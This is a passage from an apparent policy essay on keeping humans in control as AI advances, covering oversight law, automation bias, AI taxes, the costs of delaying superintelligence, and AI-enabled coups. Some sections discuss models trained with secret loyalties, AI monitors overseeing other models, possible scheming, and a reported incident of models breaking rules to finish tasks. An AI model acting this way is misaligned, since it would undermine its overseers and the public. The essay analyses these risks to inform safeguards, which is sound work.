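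These uses give people more information or help while leaving the decision with them. They are the strongest case for AI in public life, and they work even if models represent people imperfectly, since a resident can ignore bad advice. The benefit shrinks if officials use AI to refuse the extra appeals automatically, so the right to a human reply would matter more as appeals became easier to write.

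### Whether people could still object later

Brojka gives an example of people reversing the use of an automated system. Public bodies in the Netherlands and other European countries used AI to filter applicants for social aid, and it discriminated against some of them. Officials found out how the system had reached its answers, explained this to the public and removed the system. This was possible because the public bodies still had staff who understood the decisions and another way to make them.

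*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that rights to contest decisions fail if people lose the skill and standing to use them. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Procedures for contesting decisions delay this to between 25 and 35 years but don't prevent it. The simulation assumes that reliance on AI erodes human capacity, so its dates are not evidence of how fast this would happen.

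There is some evidence that relying on AI erodes people's skills. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths that can become cancer. Doctors found such growths in 28.4 percent of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it afterwards. Other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop, but it appeared within months and among experienced doctors.

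Officials could lose their skills in a similar way. Rama says that many of Albania's procurement failures come from a lack of expertise, not corruption, and that the state has invested heavily in training. If Diella takes over most of the work, the state will have less reason to pay for that training. The right to review a tender manually would still exist in ten years, but there might be few people who could recognize a rigged one.

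A government could slow this by running a random 5 percent of its tenders without AI. In a country with 4,000 tenders a year, people would handle 200 from start to finish, which would keep several teams in practice and show whether the AI was choosing different winners. Citizens could do something similar by voting in person on a few randomly chosen questions each year, without first seeing their delegate's choice. Comparing their votes with the delegates' choices would reveal any bias the delegates shared, and voters would have to keep forming opinions. Both practices would look wasteful to a finance ministry, especially in years when the AI made no mistakes, so they would probably need legal protection.

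## Keeping institutions dependent on people

Requiring officials to award some tenders without AI keeps them in practice and means the state still needs them. Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy for gradual disempowerment. Governments would measure how much influence people have, prevent AI from gaining too much, strengthen people's influence directly, and fund research on keeping whole societies aligned with human interests. The paper describes each remedy only briefly, so most details below come from existing law or other writers.

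### Measuring human influence

The most familiar candidate is labour's share of income, the part of national income that goes to workers. Suppose workers receive 60 of a country's income of 100, and AI then doubles the total to 200 while their pay stays at 60. No worker is poorer, so wage statistics would show no decline, but labour's share has halved to 30 percent.

Labour's share of income may be slow to reflect AI's effect on jobs. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect large firms to stop hiring junior staff before they dismiss anyone, because a hiring freeze causes less trouble than layoffs. They also look at where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi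 Arabia. A government that relied on AI companies as heavily as Norway and Saudi Arabia rely on oil would need its citizens' work much less.

| Indicator | Sign of lost influence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | It falls for years | It counts a chief executive's salary as labour |
| Entry-level hiring | It falls while output grows | There may be fewer young people |
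| Share of revenue from taxing people | It falls | The government may simply have cut income tax |
| Share of AI recommendations that officials reverse | It approaches zero | The recommendations may be right |

Influence over culture and policy is harder to measure. *Who's in Charge?* suggests comparing the values that human-AI teams express in their work with those that people express when they work without AI. For example, a ministry could ask twenty teams to draft the same housing policy, half of them with AI. If the AI-assisted drafts consistently gave less weight to tenants, that would be a shift nobody had chosen, and the teams with AI might still win every contract because they were faster. The difference would only be a reason to investigate, since it might result from accurate information that the AI gave the teams.

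These figures restrain no one unless a law attaches consequences to them. A legislature could pass a law today that automatically raises a tax on AI if labour's share falls below, say, 50 percent. A later legislature could repeal the automatic increase, but it would have to do so openly. *Position*, a 2026 paper that proposes taxing the tokens (pieces of text) that AI models process, argues that governments should pass such taxes before they lose their reason to look after citizens.

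### Decisions reserved for people

Laws can also limit AI's influence by requiring people to make or review certain decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in effect since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. One exception is when the person has consented, but even then they can contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

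Because of the word "solely", a company could avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommended. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of systems it classes as high-risk to design them so that overseers can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Organisations that use these systems must appoint overseers with the competence, training and authority to do this. If a system identifies someone from a distance by their face, two people must generally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

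These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products. If the length of tasks AI can complete alone doubles every four months, the rate Felstead cites, it would grow sixteenfold during the sixteen-month delay for stand-alone systems.

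The Act also sets no limit on how many cases one overseer may handle. An official who reviews 400 refused benefit claims in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. A maximum caseload would be simple to add, and inspectors could check compliance from the office's own records.

### Whether reviewers correct the machine

Human reviewers often follow bad advice, even when they are experts. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy dropped from 80 to 20 percent.

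Staff at a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania did better when a fault caused their program to show wrong risk scores for some of the children that callers reported. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the program when its score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The staff had also heard the caller's account, which the program did not use. Reviewers are probably most useful when they have information that the program doesn't use, and a law could require agencies to give it to them, for example through an interview with the applicant.

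*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help where people were better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was better.

That is a serious problem for oversight rules meant to improve accuracy. Suppose an office's AI system makes two mistakes in every 100 cases. A reviewer corrects one of them but also overturns three of the 98 correct decisions. The office then makes four mistakes instead of two, and an auditor would sensibly recommend removing the reviewer. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) proposes that agencies show their reviewers can do the job before adopting a system. This would expose oversight that exists only on paper, but fewer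 reviewers would pass as AI improves.

Sahoo would reserve the most important government decisions for human deliberation even if AI would choose better, because a society that stops deliberating loses the ability to do so. Sahoo accepts that this is inefficient. Sahoo would also let only a supermajority change the budgets of long-term institutions, so that each new crisis does not consume them. Preserving the ability to deliberate is a better reason for reserving decisions than accuracy, but it is harder to defend when a human mistake deprives someone of benefits or liberty. This suggests reserving a limited number of decisions about who holds power and what the law says, and judging routine cases mainly by their results.

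The number of people a rule requires also matters. If a law says that a human must approve every use of force, one loyal general could approve them all. If it instead requires 50,000 soldiers for the army to operate, a president planning a coup has to persuade most of them, and any large group of them can refuse. The same is true of police, tax collectors and the people who count votes. Reserving these jobs for humans would keep the state more dependent on people than requiring human approval would. This dependence would still be weaker than the old one, because a government that needs soldiers only because of a law can try to repeal the law. But while the law lasted, the soldiers would be in a position to defend it.

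### When a rival drops the human step

Drago and Laine imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's work better and faster for $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80 percent, which implies that the employee costs at least $50,000. Suppose two competing firms each need the work of 100 juniors. One keeps its staff, perhaps because it wants people who will understand the business well enough to run it in twenty years. The other switches to AI, saves at least $4 million a year, and can use the money to cut prices until the first firm also switches or closes.

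| Rule | Annual cost of keeping the staff | Annual cost of using AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | $1 million |
| Tax of $40,000 on each job that AI does | $5 million | $5 million |
| Subsidy of $40,000 for each junior employee | $1 million | $1 million |
| Every firm must keep its junior staff | $5 million | Prohibited |

Any of the measures in the last three rows would remove AI's cost advantage, but not its advantage of faster and better work. Kulveit and colleagues favour progressive taxes on the revenue AI generates, which could pay for subsidies to keep people working in key sectors. Officials would struggle to work out how many jobs an AI system was doing. A token tax avoids that problem because providers already count tokens to bill customers.

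But the rate of a token tax would have to rise as models need fewer tokens. Suppose the AI uses ten billion tokens a year for one job, at $1 per million. A tax of $4 per million would add $40,000, bringing the total to the employee's cost of $50,000. If a later model needs only a tenth as many tokens, the firm pays $1,000 for the AI and $4,000 in tax, and the employee costs ten times as much. The government could keep raising the rate, but then it would be taxing efficiency, and firms would look for AI services abroad. A common rule for the whole market, enforced on imports too, would last longer than a rate that one parliament has to keep raising.

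Taxing automation enough to stop it in every job would also give up most of what AI could produce. The same tools make more sense for a few protected steps, such as appeals to a person at a bank. If every bank must offer these appeals, none loses customers to other banks by paying for them.

### The intelligence curse

A government that succeeds in taxing AI faces a different problem, because it gains an income that does not depend on its citizens. Drago and Laine compare it to a rentier state, which lives on the proceeds of a natural resource such as oil. Such a state has less reason to build schools, because it receives the oil revenue whether or not people can read. They call the AI equivalent the *intelligence curse* and expect it to be worse, because oil runs out and needs some workers to extract it, while AI keeps improving and could also replace soldiers and officials.

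*Position* makes the same comparison, but wrongly claims that most citizens of oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". Drago and Laine use Oman as one of their counterexamples, quoting the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who compare it with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each was ruled by a single autocrat for decades afterwards, and both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money.

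Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats that rulers faced. A ruler who fears revolt builds hospitals and schools to win support. Drago and Laine accept this account of Oman but doubt that the threat of revolt will help people later, since AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolt hopeless, and a ruler who has won support this way can always return to repression.

Norway is a more hopeful case. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each citizen. But Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti that found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. Economists disagree about how general the curse is. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo,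 2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic.

The oil states therefore show that neglect is a real but avoidable danger. They can't show what would happen if a government needed nobody, because even Equatorial Guinea's president needs guards. The most useful lesson is that countries that want to share AI income fairly should set up the institutions for it now, while voters and workers can still insist on them.

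Drago and Laine would rather delay the problem than rely on redistribution alone. They want companies to build tools that make workers more productive, so that the state keeps a reason to educate people. Later, each person might have an AI agent that earns income by using that person's knowledge and taste. In 2025, they hoped that people working with AI would outperform AI alone for at least a few years. They estimated that AI was almost seven years from reliably completing month-long software tasks, assuming that the length of tasks it can complete doubles every seven months. If it doubles every four months, the estimate falls to about four years. Their main example of a tool that keeps the human in charge was the coding assistant Cursor, but AI already writes most of Anthropic's new code. The delay may still be worth having, but it looks shorter than they hoped.

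### Whether people could keep what they own

Ownership might give people power if their work no longer does. Drago and Laine suggest a sovereign wealth fund that holds public stakes in highly automated companies and must pay a fixed percentage to citizens. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets, holding shares or sitting on company boards. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest restricting what AI systems can own. Such a ban would be easy to adopt now because almost no firm would lose by it. It would prevent AI systems from formally owning wealth, but a company's human directors could still approve whatever its AI recommends.

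A public fund would do more to keep capital widely held than giving each person some shares. Trammell explains in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the capital of the rich tends to grow faster because they save more of their income and earn higher returns. Between 1980 and 2010, the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones, reportedly because they could hire better managers and choose from more investments. Small savers also missed much of the AI boom, because OpenAI and Anthropic did most of their early growing as private companies whose shares ordinary investors could not buy. If small savers earn 5 percent a year and large savers earn 8 percent, $1,000 grows in thirty years to about $4,300 for a small saver and $10,100 for a large one. A national fund could earn the higher rate for everyone.

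The main objection is that owners who contribute nothing can lose what they own. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren (2024) doubts that people could live as a class of landlords in a competitive AI economy, even if they owned all the capital at the start. Beren compares them to the feudal aristocracy in the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats began with most of the land, but the new fortunes came from factories and railways, so landowners could become unimportant without having their estates confiscated.

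People's property could also be confiscated. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, told Wiblin in an interview that people might formally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's economy while producing nothing and deciding nothing. He doubts that their property rights would necessarily survive. The law has previously denied property to people who could not resist. Enslaved people owned nothing, and in England a wife's earnings belonged to her husband until the 1870s.

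One reply is that property already depends on the state, and most states respect it. Another is that the same laws protect pensioners' and billionaires' shares, so a government that seized pensioners' shares would frighten billionaires. Duvenaud acknowledges that keeping people alive would cost such a large economy very little, and does not think they would inevitably lose their property. People would also have AI advisers to manage their investments. This partly answers Beren's objection, since aristocrats who moved their money into railways did well.

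These replies make total destitution less likely, but they don't restore bargaining power. A government could leave billionaires' shares alone and still cut the dividend, which is only a line in the budget. Citizens would be safer if the fund's payments were a constitutional right and an independent board, elected by the recipients, held and voted the fund's shares. The fund would then have a say in what AI companies did. Courts and police would still have to enforce the right to payments, which is another reason to keep people working in both.

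Competition between states could also shrink the dividend. Drago and Laine warn that a state that taxes AI to pay a basic income may fall behind one that doesn't. Suppose two AI economies each earn 30 percent a year on their capital. One reinvests everything, while the other pays a third of its earnings to citizens and grows by 20 percent a year. After ten years the first is 2.2 times as large as the second, and after twenty years it is five times as large. A government that feared its rival's army would be tempted to cut the dividend long before then.

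Two kinds of agreement would remove the temptation. Both states could promise to pay out at least a third. More than 130 governments agreed to a similar kind of minimum in 2021, a corporate tax of at least 15 percent, but that precedent is only partly encouraging because the United States later won an exemption from much of the scheme for its own multinationals. Alternatively, both states could limit growth directly, as Plan A does with its permits for robots and compute. If neither economy may grow by more than 20 percent, money beyond what that growth requires brings no advantage, so a government can pay it to citizens without falling behind in the race. Growth would also make a dividend of fixed size easier to afford. A dividend that takes 10 percent of national income today would take about 1.6 percent after ten years of 20 percent growth, though people would then receive a shrinking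 share of the wealth.

### Faster politics and laws people can read

Kulveit and colleagues also want to strengthen human influence through faster, more representative democratic processes and AI delegates. Drago and Laine explain that speed matters because a president whose office uses AI to issue orders in hours can act almost without a check if courts take years to review them. A legislature could require that any new government use of AI in policing or benefits lapse after 90 days unless legislators vote to continue it. A court with its own technical staff could be required to rule on urgent challenges within a week.

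Sahoo instead recommends slow decisions, because they give people time to think and keep them in practice. The two recommendations can apply to different decisions. A parliament or court should be able to suspend an AI system within days, since a suspension is easy to undo. Handing a public function to AI permanently should take longer, perhaps requiring two votes with an election in between.

People also have to understand what they are voting on. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems or their output to meet a high standard of human understandability, so that people can still navigate law, government and science on their own. A parliament could test a bill drafted with AI by having a dozen randomly chosen members read it and say how it would apply to ten ordinary cases. If most of them got the cases wrong, the drafters would have to simplify the bill.

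Science is more difficult because a result can be correct and useful before anyone understands it. For example, a computer can confirm every step of a proof that no mathematician can follow. Banning such results would throw away knowledge, and medicines might come too late. A narrower rule would let researchers publish these results but bar governments from basing a law or safety standard on them until independent experts could follow an explanation. A country with this rule would sometimes act later than its rivals, so the rule is easiest to keep where delay does little harm.

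### Aligning a whole society

The last remedy is research. Engineers can test whether one AI system does what its operator wants, but nobody has a comparable test for an economy or a culture made up of millions of systems that each obey someone. Kulveit and colleagues want a field that studies this directly and draws on ecology, economics and the study of institutions. Culture is one example of the need for it. Davidson, who disputes much of their argument, agrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that AI removes the old pressure on cultures to keep people alive, and no agency is responsible for replacing that pressure.

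Sahoo proposes barriers between domains so that a loss of human influence in one does not spread to others. Limits on companies' political spending would keep companies from buying laws, and cultural institutions would have funding that neither ministers nor firms could cut. Such rules already vary much between countries, so economists could test the idea without waiting for more capable AI, by comparing whether automation has weakened workers' political influence less where the barriers are stronger.

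Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan, and these remedies do not amount to one. Taxes and reserved decisions do not survive competition unless other countries adopt them too, and rights to a dividend depend on a state that may no longer need the people who hold them. The measures are more useful together. Soldiers and judges whom the state still needs can defend a dividend, and people with a secure income can afford to refuse an order or go on strike. Indicators could warn them while refusing would still have an effect.

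## What these regimes cost and who gains power from them

Most remedies for a loss of human control would slow AI down or create an authority to police it. A slowdown would delay any benefits from AI, and an authority strong enough to enforce one could end up serving a dictator or a few companies.

### Lives lost during a delay

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. On this view, building it would be more like having risky surgery for a fatal illness than playing Russian roulette.

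If superintelligence eventually prevented all of these deaths, each year of delay would cost 62 million lives. A catastrophe that killed everyone would cost eight billion. A one-year delay therefore saves as many lives as it costs if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by

62 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.78 percentage points.

This holds even if the cures take ten years to develop, because the delay still makes each cure arrive a year later. But the threshold depends on what AI can do and whose lives count.

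| Assumption | Risk reduction that justifies a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| AI ends death from disease and ageing for the eight billion people alive | 0.78 points |
| AI adds only 20 years to each of their lives | 0.26 points |
| As in the first row, but 100 billion future people also count | 0.06 points |
| As in the first row, but 10²³ future people also count | Less than a trillionth of a point |

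In the second row, people who die during the delay each lose 20 extra years. A catastrophe would take 60 years from the average person: the roughly 40 they have left without AI, plus the 20 extra.

Lost income raises the amount of risk a delay must remove to be worthwhile. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, notes that American agencies value a life at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000, more than the roughly $85,000 of economic output per person each year. If AI would double that output, a year's delay would cost each American $85,000, so it would have to remove a further 0.85 percentage points of risk. This overstates the loss somewhat, because a second $85,000 is worth less to people than the first.

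These thresholds are low compared with some estimates of the danger. At current death rates, about 92 percent of people would survive Plan A's delay from 2030 to 2040. With Kokotajlo's 15 percent risk of catastrophe under the plan, about 78 percent could expect to benefit (0.92 × 0.85). Going ahead in 2030 would save more people only if the risk then were below about 22 percent. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project has used a 75 percent risk for development at full speed.

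A halt lasting decades is harder to justify on these terms. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, a halt longer than about thirteen years would cause more deaths than it prevented, even if it removed all the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban, regard catastrophe as almost certain, which would justify a much longer halt.

### How long to wait

Bostrom also calculates the best length of delay. Let *p* be the risk today, *r* the rate at which safety research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the annual death rates before and after superintelligence. The delay that gives people the most years of life is

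*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If research reduces the risk by a tenth each year, the optimal wait under the formula is 9.4 years when the risk starts at 50 percent, eight months when it starts at 20 percent, and zero when it starts at 5 percent.

Bostrom sets the annual death rate, *m*₀, at one in 40, because the average person has about 40 years left to live. This overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Among eight billion people, it would mean 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. With the actual rate of 0.78 percent, the recommended wait at a 20 percent risk rises from eight months to about eleven years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, since the death rate will rise as the people now alive grow old, but Bostrom's figures still greatly overstate the case for haste.

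The best length of wait also depends on other assumptions. With Bostrom's own death rate and a 20 percent risk, it rises from eight months to 2.6 years if each later year of life is valued 3 percent less than the one before. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best choice is to go ahead immediately.

### Future generations and consent

Bostrom's calculation deliberately leaves out people not yet born. In 2003 he had concluded that a utilitarian who counts everyone who might ever live should accept a delay of more than ten million years to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

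Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, gives two reasons to ignore such numbers. The first is that nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years. The second is that AI systems that destroyed humanity, unlike an asteroid that sterilised the Earth, would presumably build a civilisation of their own, so the universe might still fill with intelligent life.

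Barnett is right to distrust calculations that rely on 10²³ people, but the case for delay doesn't depend on them. At today's birth rate, 100 billion people will be born in under eight centuries, and counting them equally with the living cuts the threshold from 0.78 to 0.06 points. Many people would also care whether those lives belonged to their own descendants or to machines that had killed them.

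Häggström adds in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom acknowledges that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from haste than young and comfortable people. A halt would also be imposed without consent, and would harm dying people who would have taken the risk.

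Jan Kulveit, who led the work on gradual disempowerment, objected in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people want more than long and pleasant lives. They may also want the world to continue after them, or to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that the analysis covers only one part of what matters and that AI could help people understand the world better. But people could understand the world and still lose their say in it, and counting life-years doesn't measure that loss.

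### Whether waiting makes AI safer

To apply any of these thresholds, governments need to know how much a year of delay reduces the risk, and nobody has measured that. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points and reject a ten-year delay that lowered it by one, but he doubts that delay would reduce the risk much.

In Gan's model, a developer spends a year putting all its compute into safety research, then follows its original eighteen-month development schedule. Because its total compute has grown, development takes a smaller share and the rest still goes to safety. Customers get nothing for thirty months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent, even if safety research is only about 70 percent as productive as Gan assumes in the central case. If regulators could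 rule out productivity below the central assumption, a shorter version of the plan would leave the same risk, and customers would lose about 4 percent.

If safety research is only half as productive as assumed, no policy in the model can keep the monthly risk below Gan's limit without delaying development by more than a year. If the research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the risk. One rule that cuts the compute for improving models then adds 5.4 percentage points, because people are exposed to each dangerous model for longer. Gan took the main inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the percentages are illustrations, but a slowdown without a large safety programme is clearly not worth the delay.

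Such a programme would justify heavy spending even without a slowdown. Jones finds that spending at least 1 percent of national output a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios considered, without counting future generations. The average justified level across simulations is above 8 percent. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, although Jones does not claim this was the right amount.

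Bostrom expects safety research to achieve the most just after developers become able to build the dangerous system, because researchers can then test the system itself. He recommends moving quickly to that point and then pausing, usually for months or a few years. This would suit someone who controlled every project, but if companies were competing, the pause would come just when a company had the most to gain by breaking it.

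### Relying on markets and liability

Barnett would not slow AI down. Planes, cars, elevators and anaesthesia became safer because millions of people used them, problems appeared and engineers fixed them, a process that a pause interrupts. Language models seem to be following the same course, since they have become better at doing what users want and obeying safety rules. Companies also have a commercial reason to be careful, because customers abandon unreliable products and injured people can sue.

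The history of these technologies is good evidence about accidents that society can survive, but weaker evidence that markets were enough, because the United States has licensed pilots and certified aircraft since 1926 under a law the aviation industry asked for. One reader of Barnett's essay pointed out that learning from experience is easier when change is gradual, which is a reason not to speed AI up.

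Barnett wrote in January 2026, six months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. That attack fits a pattern described in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), which suggests that current models break rules to complete their assigned tasks and do not secretly pursue goals of their own. If so, developers can learn from such incidents and use some models to monitor others, as Barnett would hope. But the same piece cannot rule out that more capable models will start to scheme, and a developer might not get a second chance if they do.

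Liability works badly for very large disasters. If damages were $10 million per death, a company worth $1 trillion could compensate the families of 100,000 people. If its model killed a million people, at least nine tenths of the damages would go unpaid, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Lawmakers could make companies pay earlier by requiring insurance or allowing damages for near misses, but no insurer could cover the largest losses.

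Fear of the catastrophe itself might not restrain companies either. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe hurts every competitor equally, whoever causes it. If a company's rival will launch anyway, the company faces the same danger whether or not it launches first, so only the prize for being first affects its decision. If holding back would lower the risk, as in Roussel and colleagues' model, fear can still stop a race.

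Markets and liability therefore look adequate for ordinary accidents but not for irreversible ones. They also do little about concentrated power, since courts would probably not penalize a company that had helped a president stay in office illegally.

### How a few people could seize power

Barnett's other objection, that slowing AI requires coercion, is harder to answer. Bostrom warns that the apparatus needed to enforce a pause could push the world toward totalitarianism. If governments exempted national security from a pause, AI work would move into the military, where the public sees less and leaders could more easily use it to stage a coup.

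Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, explain how a small group could use AI to take over a state. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of their report, names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the likeliest plotters, even in established democracies. A coup has always needed many people to cooperate, and AI could do their work. Three conditions would make this easier, and a captured enforcement body could contribute to each of them:

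- *AI systems are loyal to one leader.* If AI agents carried out inspections and answered only to the president, they could search an opponent's offices without any of them refusing or telling a journalist.
- *AI systems have secret loyalties.* An executive might train a model to obey a hidden master, and a corrupt inspector could certify it as safe.
- *A few people have exclusive access.* A licensing agency could approve one friendly company and reject its rivals, leaving a handful of people with the best AI for cyberattacks, weapons design and persuasion.

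Companies could capture the agency too. If its inspectors come from three large developers and expect to return to them, they may come to see those companies' methods as the only safe ones. A start-up with a different method would then fail inspection even if nobody had taken a bribe.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several groups. They also want governments to supervise the leading projects more closely, set principles for their own use of AI and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Some of these measures need an inspector with deep access, so removing the inspector would also remove a defence against coups.

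### Whether a race would concentrate power more

Supporters of regulation reply that an unregulated race would be worse. If AI made research ten times faster, a company six months ahead would have a lead equal to five years of progress at today's pace. It might then be able to defeat its rivals or its own government. A slowdown would keep a six-month lead small by limiting how much progress a company could make in that time.

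The argument is convincing if self-improvement turns out to be fast. If progress stays slow enough for competitors to keep up, as the leading American companies have so far, the market can spread power without a regulator. Even then, a few firms may control the supply of chips and data centres. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* raises this danger for Europe in particular.

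The design of a slowdown matters more than its length. Plan A would keep several companies at the frontier and publish their research. A halt that ended with a single global project, as MIRI's researchers suggest, would remove the competitors who might expose or resist a seizure of power. *It's 2030* recommends restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks, because broad limits on access could leave the best AI to a privileged few. This approach makes sense for dangers such as bioweapons, but it would be hard to apply to self-improvement, where the risk is hardest to measure and proof may come too late.

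### Safeguards against capture

| Safeguard | Abuse it makes harder | Abuse it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual inspection without a central regulator | One government or company taking over the whole inspectorate | A government turning AI against its own citizens |
| Privacy-preserving checks | Inspectors reading private conversations or stealing designs | Misuse that only the conversations would reveal |
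| Judicial review | Refusing licences to critics, or searching their premises without cause | Abuse that is over before a court rules |
| Expiry dates | Temporary powers becoming permanent by default | Legislators renewing them out of habit |

*Mutual inspection* works best between rivals, since each has a reason to report the other's cheating. But it does little to protect citizens from their own government. American and Chinese inspectors might each accept any use of AI by the other government's security service, as long as it trained no forbidden models.

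*Privacy-preserving checks* would measure how much computing a data centre does, and whether it is training a model, without recording what customers ask. One of Plan A's authors at the AI Futures Project said the plan would still work if operators kept no data from a much larger share of customer use. Auditors looking for secret loyalties in a model need to see its training data and weights, so a reasonable rule would keep customers' conversations private but let auditors inspect the training process. The government's own use of AI should not get this privacy protection, because those records might show the first signs of a coup.

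Officials will resist showing classified records to outsiders. *It's 2030* suggests using an AI monitor, which could read far more than any human inspector. The monitor would report violations, and nothing else, to a court or legislature, and its memory would then be erased. Whoever trained the monitor could also give it a secret loyalty, so the court should choose the supplier, or preferably two suppliers.

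*Judicial review* would let a company appeal against losing its licence and require inspectors to get a warrant before searching private premises. Its weakness is speed, since American courts and legislatures have adopted AI much more slowly than the executive. Giving judges, legislators and journalists access to strong models would help them keep up. That access would not help if the executive ignored a ruling, which is another reason to keep soldiers and police human.

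Expiry dates address Bostrom's worry that a short pause could become a permanent ban. Each time a pause is due to end, waiting a little longer may look prudent. Requiring renewal forces a decision, but governments often renew such powers automatically. American presidents, for example, have extended the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. A stronger rule would require a larger majority for each renewal, but a minority of legislators could then eventually end a limit that was still preventing a catastrophe.
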